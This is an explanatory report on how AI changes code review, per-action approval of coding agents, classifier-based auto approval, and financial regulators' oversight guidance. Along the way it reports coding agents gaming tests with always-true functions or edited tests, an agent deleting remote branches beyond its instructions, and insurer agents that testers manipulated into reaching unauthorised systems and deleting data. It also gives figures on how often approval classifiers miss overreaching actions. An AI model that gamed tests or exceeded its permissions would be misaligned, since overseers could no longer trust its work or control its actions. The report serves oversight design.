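The most detailed evidence on how AI affects code review comes from one mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

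The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The researchers compared how a developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed among colleagues whose use stayed the same that month. They attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI at April 2026 usage levels. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted the tools, and the rest of the rise came with accumulated use. The gain was about 44 per cent in newer repositories (stores of a project's code), but in those created before 2022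 it was 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level because the company also had more developers, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

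Percentages hide part of the change, because the total was growing. The table applies them to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, which had become about 310 by April 2026:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed | 19 | 260 |

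People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment.

A reviewer may read a short, correct change carefully and approve it without comment. But the changes were getting longer and reviewers had about twice as many to handle, so it would be surprising if careful reviewers had nothing to say about so many more of them.

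Careful review also remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours to go from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer pull requests received human comments. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

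### Whether quality suffered

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers opened about the same mix of bug fixes and new features in the same repository after merging an AI-written pull request as they did after other pull requests. The differences were 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and neither was statistically significant.

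The merge rate is less reassuring. It fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers call essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Even a stable merge rate would be weak evidence of quality when the company has relaxed the review that decides what merges.

Bug fixes are another reason for caution. Comparing developers with themselves, the researchers estimate that pull requests for bug fixes grew 2.6 times and those for new features 2.1 times. The extra fixes may have cleared up old problems or repaired faults in the new code. The data did not include the company's issue tracker, which might have shown which.

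The researchers acknowledge other limits. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they may have given it the safer changes. Two stricter statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects on output. Counting reversals and quick fixes also misses faults that are discovered months later, and the study did not measure outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new repositories, so the researchers consider its gains closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

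The study does establish a change in who reads the code. A manager who tracked only merged pull requests, the measure named in the target, would have seen a success and missed this change.

### From more code to more releases

If review were the main obstacle, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier. Commits rose by 180 per cent after developers adopted all three generations of tools, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30 per cent.

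These two numbers do not cover the same tools. The 180 per cent includes agents that work alone, while the 30 per cent leaves them out because they cannot publish a release by themselves. The table leaves them out throughout. It shows the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the last column adds the two effects, as the paper does:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Both |
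|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 969.5 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 145.0 |
| Pull requests opened | 11.0 | 65.5 | 76.5 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | 30.5 |

The increase shrinks by 114.5 percentage points between commits and releases. Of those points, 68.5, or about 60 per cent, disappear before anyone opens a pull request, when a reviewer would normally not have seen the code. The simplest reading is that much of the gap has nothing to do with reviewers, though slow review could still contribute to this early drop if developers held back work because the queue was long, or put more commits into each request.

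The other 46 points are lost between opening a pull request and publishing a release. That interval includes review, but also testing, combining changes and deciding when a new version is worth publishing. A team may also put twice as many improvements into each release without releasing more often. The study is consistent with a bottleneck in review, but it can't show how large the bottleneck is because none of the outcomes in the table measures review by itself.

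Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If people's effort stays the same and the previous stage produces *x* times as much as before, their estimates imply that the next stage produces

(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Doubling the input raises output by about 43 per cent. Even unlimited input raises it by only about 59 per cent, because people still have to do their part. The authors call the model highly stylised. They fitted it to autocomplete, and it underestimates what agents achieve at the middle stages, probably because agents help with those stages directly. An agent that reviewed code well would loosen the limit further.

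### Agents' pull requests in public

Public repositories show how reviewers treat agents' work. Much of the research uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes how AIDev identifies these pull requests through agents' accounts, labels and other traces. The collection will therefore miss code that developers generated with AI and submitted under their own names. Detailed review records are available for 33,596 of the pull requests, 65 per cent of which come from OpenAI's Codex.

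Reviewers reject many pull requests from agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 4,274 (39 per cent) of 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular projects were never merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 1,497 (46 per cent) of 3,225 bug fixes that four agents other than Codex wrote or helped to write.

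Pull requests can be rejected without a reviewer finding a fault. Studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that most rejected requests failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the software did not build or pass its tests. In one of these studies, most rejected requests had no comments on specific lines. Volunteers who run public projects can ignore a stranger's pull request more easily than an employee can ignore a colleague's, so rejection rates partly measure how much attention maintainers are willing to give.

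Most agent pull requests seem to get some human attention. Of the 11,048 closed requests, 1,249 (11 per cent) had no human comment, and a person may have looked at some of those without writing anything. But automated reviewers appear more often on agents' requests than on people's.

Evidence on speed is mixed. He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents' pull requests merged faster than people's but were accepted less often. At the company they studied, AI-written requests took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Public projects may merge the easy requests quickly and leave the rest unmerged, while a company has to deal with almost everything its employees submit.

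These studies provide much more evidence about what reviewers stopped than about what they let through. He et al. cite one finding that agent-written code "churns more", meaning that developers rewrite more of it after adding it. Some of this rewriting may fix defects that passed review, but programmers also rewrite code that works.

### AI reviewers

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two camps of developers. One sees human review as the bottleneck limiting AI's benefits, while the other wants people to stay accountable and involved at every step. AI reviewers appeal to both camps because they can assist human reviewers or replace them.

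Yang and colleagues tested how many real bugs AI reviewers find. They took 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half the cases, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, somebody found it afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the code as it stood at the time and was not told that it contained a bug. The reviewer succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

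The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed. It averaged 71.9 per cent, up from 47.7 per cent for a model released about five months earlier. Each review cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes. At that price, the 44 pull requests that a developer at He's company opens in a month would cost about $130 to review, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

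People alone scored 50 per cent, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. With that mixture, people and the best AI reviewer together would catch all of the first half and 64.2 per cent of the second, or

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 82.1 per cent.

Removing the human reviewers would therefore lower the catch rate from 82.1 to 71.9 per cent, and removing the AI would lower it to 50 per cent. On these figures, the AI is the better choice for a team that can use only one. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found. It also measures what people caught under normal workloads, so a tired reviewer with twice as many requests might add much less.

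The AI reviewers performed up to 25.5 per cent worse on code from two large private repositories at one company than on the public projects. Only 22.8 per cent of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1 per cent in the public projects, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. The rest may reflect specialised knowledge that the models never learned. The models may also have seen some of the public code in training, which would inflate the public results.

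The AI reviewers had particular trouble with large changes and bug fixes, which agents produced more of at He's company. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI was better at finding severe bugs. It might make sense to leave design and clarity to people, but they would still have to read the code to judge either.

A team needs to know an AI reviewer's false alarm rate as well as its catch rate, because a reviewer that objected to every line would catch every bug. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug, and that an AI reviewer leaves six comments on each pull request, about as many as the best one did in the test. If it catches 72 per cent of the bugs, 36 of its 6,000 comments point to a serious one. Some of the others may be useful too, but going through all 6,000 at one minute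 each would take 100 hours. Approval fatigue could then return, with developers dismissing comments unread.

Yang and colleagues cite two studies of AI code review, both of which predate the newest models. In a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close. In a controlled experiment, AI reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save time. A team could measure its own rate of false alarms by having someone judge a random sample of the comments.

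AI reviewers offer weaker protection against a malicious insider than their catch rates suggest. Some reviewers in the test trusted a misleading description or comment that came with the code. A dishonest programmer could deliberately write one and reword it until the AI reviewer found nothing wrong. Human colleagues can be fooled too, but they may wonder why the same change keeps coming back.

An AI reviewer could probably satisfy PCI DSS's general requirement to review custom software, if it checks for security weaknesses and the company fixes them before release. A company that also kept a human reviewer would have to meet the stricter requirements for manual review. A company that cares only about compliance therefore has a reason to remove the human reviewer, even though a human and an AI together catch more bugs.

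### Whose approval counts

Many teams set their code-hosting platform to block a merge until someone other than the author has approved the change. When an agent is the author, this rule no longer guarantees that two people took part. With GitHub's Copilot agent, for example, a maintainer assigns a task, and the agent writes the change and opens the pull request from its own account. If the maintainer then approves it, the record shows two accounts even though only one person was involved.

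There is a reasonable case for counting that approval, since the maintainer did not write the code, knows what it was supposed to do, and may be the only person on the project. A maintainer who reads the code could catch many of the agent's mistakes. But the approval gives no protection against the maintainer, who could ask the agent for a back door and then approve it. Maintainers, like other users who approve their own agents' work, also have less reason to refuse than a colleague would.

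SLSA's Level 4 requires two trusted persons. The maintainer can be one, but a colleague must also review the change. PCI DSS is less clear. If the agent is the "originating code author", the maintainer is someone else and may review the code. Management must still approve it, which brings in a second person unless the maintainer also has that role. It would be safer for a platform to treat whoever gave the agent the task as the author, and not count that person's approval toward the reviews required for a merge.

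He's company let automatic approval replace human approval for some changes, which saved time but would not meet SLSA's Level 4 on any branch that requires two people. If an AI reviewer's approval counts as one of the two, a single person can merge a change with the AI's help. That approval is an even weaker check if the same person can edit the AI reviewer's instructions, for the same reason that an engineer should not control the agent that approves her release.

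He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests don't need human review, and track the code that people no longer read. A correction to a help page might need only an AI reviewer, while a change to login or payment code would need two human reviewers. The rule should depend on which files a change touches rather than on its description, because otherwise an agent could get a risky change approved by calling it minor.

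### Development without human readers

StrongDM, a security software company, went further. In July 2025, three of its staff started a team that would write no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), written by the company's co-founder, who was one of the three, also sets out the rule that people must not review code. People write specifications and describe what users should be able to do, and agents write and test the software until it meets those descriptions.

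Ordinary tests were not enough because the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe a user's task from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the code. A language model judges what fraction of attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

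The team also built working copies of services its software connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services. Willison saw the system in October 2025, when the team was three months old. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026), he compares the scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team.

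This approach has advantages over a hurried human reviewer who approves 150 pull requests without comment. Running the software reveals faults that are hard to find by reading the code, and the team can repeat every scenario after every change. If the agents cannot see the scenarios, they cannot easily write code that only appears to work.

But scenarios test only the situations that somebody thought of. Unless real use resembles the scenarios, thousands of successful runs don't show that faults are rare, and an attacker deliberately looks for situations that the scenarios don't cover. StrongDM's software controls who may use which services, so one wrong permission could matter more than thousands of satisfied users. Willison remarks that security software is the last thing one would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

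The copies can also be wrong. According to Willison, agents built them largely from the services' public documentation, although the team checked them against widely used software that connects to the real services. If a copy and the product misread the documentation in the same way, the scenario will pass but the product will fail for customers. Neither McCarthy nor Willison reports how many defects reached users, so readers cannot yet compare the method with ordinary review.

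Cost may limit who can copy this approach. McCarthy suggests that a team has room to improve if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him far less at that price. For comparison, developers at He's company used $856 worth of Claude Code, their main AI coding tool, in April 2026.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that nobody can trace a fault to a responsible person when no human reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copy used for testing. A company can partly address this by naming someone who answers for each release. But that person could say only that the test scenarios passed, and might not know why the software failed or whether the same mistake exists elsewhere. In ordinary review, at least one colleague has had the chance to understand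 the code.

The method McCarthy describes would probably not satisfy PCI DSS for a company that handles card payments. The standard calls for evidence that a person or tool reviewed the code changes, and scenarios test the software's behavior without examining its code. The company could add an AI reviewer that checks every change for security weaknesses without breaking the ban on human review, but it would have to drop the ban to claim SLSA's Level 4.

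## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Code review takes place after an agent has finished its work. People can also check an agent while it is working, by having it ask for permission before it runs a command, sends a payment or changes a file. This is the most literal form of a human in the loop. Every answer leaves a record, and Anthropic has published figures on how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, respond.

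### Before, after or on a trigger

An agent's software can ask for approval before an action, let the user review the result afterwards, or work alone and escalate only when a set condition is met, such as a third failed attempt. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Claude Code setting that lets the agent edit project files freely, with the user reviewing the changes later.

The choice depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. Programmers' tools usually keep earlier versions of each file, so there is little risk in reviewing an edit afterwards, but nobody can unsend an email. Escalation requires the least human attention, but a person never sees a harmful action that doesn't meet the condition for escalation.

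Some triggers for approval are fixed rules in the harness, the software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) places approval gates there. Other triggers depend on the agent's own judgement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped without being interrupted, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and to get approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

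### What a request should show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete branches it found on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

A request that showed only the command and a button would have been easy to approve by mistake. The user would probably have noticed the misunderstanding if the request had shown that the command would permanently delete 14 branches from the team's server, including three that held work saved nowhere else.

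*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how to document and test agents, says approvers should see the specific resource an action will affect. It also counts showing the consequences as evidence that approval works. A good request should also quote the instruction the agent thinks it is following. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that the same action can be acceptable or forbidden depending on authorisation, so the user may not be able to decide from the command alone whether to agree.

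### A 97 per cent approval rate

Claude Code's users approve almost every action the agent proposes. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 per cent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 per cent and suggested that many users were approving actions by reflex.

A high approval rate can mean that a careful user is checking a reliable agent, or that an inattentive user is missing an unreliable agent's bad requests. If the user never refuses a good request, the refusal rate is the share of requests that are bad multiplied by the share of those bad requests that the user catches. A refusal rate of 3 per cent could therefore mean that 3 per cent of requests were bad and the user caught them all, or that 30 per cent were bad and the user caught one in ten. The second case is unlikely for routine coding, but the approval rate alone doesn't rule it out.

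Software that learns from approvals has to adopt one of these readings. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with its user. In a test with an invented user who approved 95 per cent of requests, the system inferred a preference for fewer check-ins and let low-risk plans go ahead without approval, though it kept the check for security-sensitive files. The inference may well have been right, but an inattentive user who approved requests as often would also get fewer checks.

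Users are more willing to refuse a plan than a permission request. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, according to Anthropic. Many of these refusals must be about taste rather than danger. Still, users see a plan once, and it concerns what they want, while they can get dozens of permission requests a day about details.

The 97 per cent figure also excludes actions the agent took without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. About 62 per cent had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

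### How supervision changes with experience

People give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

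Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Other explanations are possible, some of which it mentions. Claude Code at the time required new users to approve each action by default, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. The interruptions are also weak evidence about safety, because none of the five most common reasons for them was explicitly to prevent harm. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed at 17 per cent by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive.

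The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

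Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. But Claude could not detect reviews that took place later in a customer's own systems. All the data come from one company's models, and nearly half of the actions by customers' agents were in software engineering, where people can often test an agent's work by running it. The figures do not show whether anyone read a request before approving it.

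Anthropic concludes that it is too early for rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since such rules would slow the use of its product, but the approval data support its point about friction. The argument is weaker for payments, where a second person's approval also prevents anyone from acting alone. It also depends on someone being awake to intervene.

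### Testing whether approval works

Hsu and his co-authors require more than an approval prompt before a firm can claim that people approve an agent's actions. Their scale of autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within set limits without anyone's approval at the time. At T2, a person approves every material action. If the logs show that people accept actions reflexively, they reclassify the agent as T3, the level for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises.

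The first measure is approval latency, the time between request and answer. Very short times can prove that a reviewer wasn't reading, since nobody can read 200 words in two seconds. Long times prove less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. The edit rate is more informative, since people who correct a proposal have usually understood at least part of it. Neither the approval rate nor the rejection rate shows whether the decisions were right, so someone also needs to check a sample of them.

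The most direct test is again to plant errors, such as a payment to the right supplier with two digits of the amount swapped. The system blocks these actions even if the reviewer approves them. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of such errors, the chance of catching all of *n* independent tests is *cⁿ*. Ten tests are therefore not many, because a reviewer who misses about one error in four would still catch all ten about 5 per cent of the time.

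Anthropic commissioned a large test of this kind. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the system would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

Approval fatigue seems to explain part of this. Anthropic reports that testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest, for example by working faster. But fatigue cannot be the main explanation, because testers missed about 83 per cent of the commands even early on. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

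The testers had little at stake because they were not working on their own code. An engineer whose mistake could take down a live service might read more carefully. In the lending experiment, by contrast, bankers often ignored the AI's advice, but they were choosing between two applicants rather than trying to get past an interruption.

### Approval by a second model

If people approve almost everything, software could approve the routine actions for them. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, a second model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an optional research preview. On every plan, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode.

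Fixed rules settle the simplest cases first. Reading a file or editing one inside the project usually needs no review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which compares them with what the user asked for. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so it can't depend on them the way a human checker may depend on the maker's account.

In the original design, a quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 actions by agents its own employees were using, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions:

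| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the slower check greatly reduces wrong blocks but lets more harmful actions through. An agent that took 200 harmless actions in a night would be wrongly blocked about 17 times with the quick check alone and about once with both. Wrong blocks are also a safety problem, because users who keep getting them may switch the check off or grant broader permissions, as *Same Operation, Different Permission* warns.

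The 17 per cent miss rate applies only to overreaching actions. If one action in 1,000 overreached, 20,000 actions would include 20 overreaching ones, and the classifier would let three or four through. But the rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses among 52 actions. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

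The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, far more than the paid testers did. It stopped 800 that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. Using both would have caught 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. Willison notes that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent through.

These commands were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests deliberately written to leave the scope or risk unclear, and found a far higher miss rate.

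Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

All these comparisons are with ordinary users, many of whom barely read the requests. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent miss rate "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Some customers follow a similar rule. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action himself when a session touches live infrastructure.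 A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

### A request at twenty past ten

Approval before action works only if the user is there to answer. Long unattended runs were rare when Anthropic measured them. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only one in 1,000 lasted more than about 45 minutes. But some people now leave agents running overnight. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

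Suppose a user starts an eight-hour task at 22:00 and goes to bed. At 22:20 the agent needs permission to install a new component on a shared test server. The possible responses differ in how much work gets done by 06:00 and in when a person decides:

| Response | Work done by 06:00 | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| The agent waits | 20 minutes | At 06:00, about this action |
| The agent proceeds | 8 hours | Not before the action |
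| A standing permission covers the action | 8 hours | Before 22:00, about actions of this kind |
| The agent skips the action and does other work | 6 hours 5 minutes | At 06:00, about this action |

Waiting wastes nearly the whole night, while proceeding without approval removes the checkpoint. With a standing permission, the user decides the evening before, knowing less about what the agent will need. The last row assumes that a quarter of the remaining work depends on the component, so the agent can complete the other three quarters. If all the remaining work depended on it, skipping the action would be no better than waiting.

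A standing permission, like a shopping mandate, is safer if it is narrow and expires. For example, the user could allow the agent to install components from an approved list on that one server until 06:00. Hsu and colleagues' controls include credentials that expire after a set time. An approval that a user types into a conversation with Claude Code covers only the action it names, unless the user makes it a standing permission.

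Requests should expire for the same reason that approvals of changes to live systems should. By 06:00 the request is nearly eight hours old, and a colleague may have changed the server since it was made.

When nobody answers an approval request, the software should normally refuse the action, as IMDA recommends. Claude Code's unattended runs start in manual mode, which denies any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged another way to approve it. In auto mode, Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier gives no verdict. But refusal can be harmful halfway through a job, such as when the agent has moved half the records from one database to another. The agent should get permission for the whole move before starting, or be able to restore the original state.

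The classifier blocks actions that would violate an instruction such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it," but Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. An overnight session is likely to be long, so it is safer to put the restriction in a fixed rule. Replit's customer had no such rule when he declared his freeze.

Batching requests reduces interruptions. If an agent meets five obstacles one after another and waits until morning each time, the task takes six nights. If it can foresee all five, it can ask about them together at 22:00 and finish in one night. Requests that arise overnight can wait in a list until morning if the agent has other work to do.

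A batch can also hide a bad request among good ones, as the pop-up at Citigroup did with its 711 warnings. A user might reasonably approve 30 similar file changes together, but a deletion should be listed and approved separately.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total during an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An unattended run has no user to ask, so the software originally ended the run at that point. According to Anthropic, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing work to mistaken blocks, but it also gives a malfunctioning agent more time to try other actions, some of which the classifier may fail to block.

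When the user returns at 06:00, the handoff takes longer than reading the latest request. For agents that ask for help, Hsu and colleagues would measure how long the person takes to acknowledge the request, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent did in between. If the user opens the request at 06:00 but needs 25 minutes to work out what has changed, acknowledgement takes 7 hours 40 minutes and competent control takes 8 hours 5 minutes. An approval at 06:01 would seem prompt to the user, but it would come 24 minutes before they understood the situation.

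## What financial regulators now ask of firms that use agents

Unlike a software team, a bank has to satisfy its regulators when it decides how often its agent asks for permission. In 2026, regulators began to give more specific advice about when an agent needs a person's approval. The advice with the widest reach comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which published a draft of its sound practices on AI on 10 June and the final version on 15 October.

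The practices cover all types of financial institution but are not binding. The draft describes its 12 practices as a menu, disclaims any intention to set an international standard, and notes that firms must still obey local law. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Skadden, nevertheless predicts that they will influence how national supervisors work, so a bank that does less may have to explain why.

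### Six forms of oversight

Sound Practice 10 calls for human oversight that suits the materiality of an AI system (how much its use matters to the firm) and its risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft describes six common forms:

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Responding to automated alerts |
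| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its guardrails | Overseeing a highly autonomous agent |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's output | Reconsidering a refused loan |

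A firm can combine these forms of oversight. It might approve an agent's large payments one by one, monitor the small ones, and keep a kill switch for both. The draft associates agents with human in command, the form in which the person is furthest from any single action. The person in command of a payment agent may never see a payment, so a carelessly set guardrail can go unnoticed for years, as the $2 billion limit at Citigroup's London desk did.

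The draft calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". To create that incentive, it suggests performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. This is sensible but easy to get wrong, because reviewers would refuse cases needlessly if a bank rewarded refusals and approve them without proper scrutiny if it rewarded speed. The bank could instead have an experienced colleague decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the reviewer's answers, and compare the results.

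The draft recommends that people other than a system's designers and builders monitor it after launch. This is another application of segregation of duties. Its drawback is that the builders know best where the system is likely to fail, so the draft also recommends training staff for the stage of the system's life that they oversee.

### The draft's steps for agents

The draft treats agents separately because they "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight", according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). An agent could depart from the firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene.

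The draft suggests that firms list actions an agent may never take and actions that need approval, such as high-risk steps or anything outside its original scope. Each agent should have its own documented identity. Firms should also try to make their agents misbehave before an attacker does. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), an article on the final report, describes a large life insurer that did this. Testers could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A list of prohibited actions would do little to stop such an agent if the list existed only in the agent's instructions.

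The strictest suggestions concern money and include human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, an audit trail of the agent's transactions, and restrictions on direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. The draft does not specify the value. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments a day, of which 900 are for 300 euros, 90 for 4,000 and ten for 50,000, making 1.13 million euros in total. With a threshold of 10,000 euros, people approve ten payments, which make up 44 per cent of the total value. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 euros raises this to 100 payments and 76 per cent of the value. That is ten times as many approvals for less than twice the value, and 270,000 euros a day still goes out without approval.

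Restricting access to the payment system protects small payments too. If the agent can only prepare payments, an attacker who takes control of it cannot send any money directly. But then a clerk has to release all 1,000 payments and is likely to stop reading them.

The draft recommends that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's suggestions unchanged, and that they record the agent's intermediate steps and the tools it uses. An agent that searches 5,000 customer records to find one customer's address may still give the correct answer, so only the record of its searches would reveal the problem.

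According to the draft, this monitoring may have to be continuous or "performed by AI". The Asian Banker headlined its coverage *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Even then, under the draft, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability".

### What respondents said about the draft

The industry largely accepted the general approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large financial firms, welcomed the draft in a letter of 21 July. According to its summary in *Global Correspondence*, GFMA particularly supports the focus on outcomes and the freedom for firms to adapt existing processes. It also asked the FSB to keep coordinating with other standard-setters so that international firms do not face conflicting demands. Large firms stand to benefit from flexible guidance, but their case for it is reasonable,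 since a payment threshold that suits a global bank would make no sense for a small insurer.

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also found the practices comprehensive and generally clear. Some of the sharpest criticism came from individuals.

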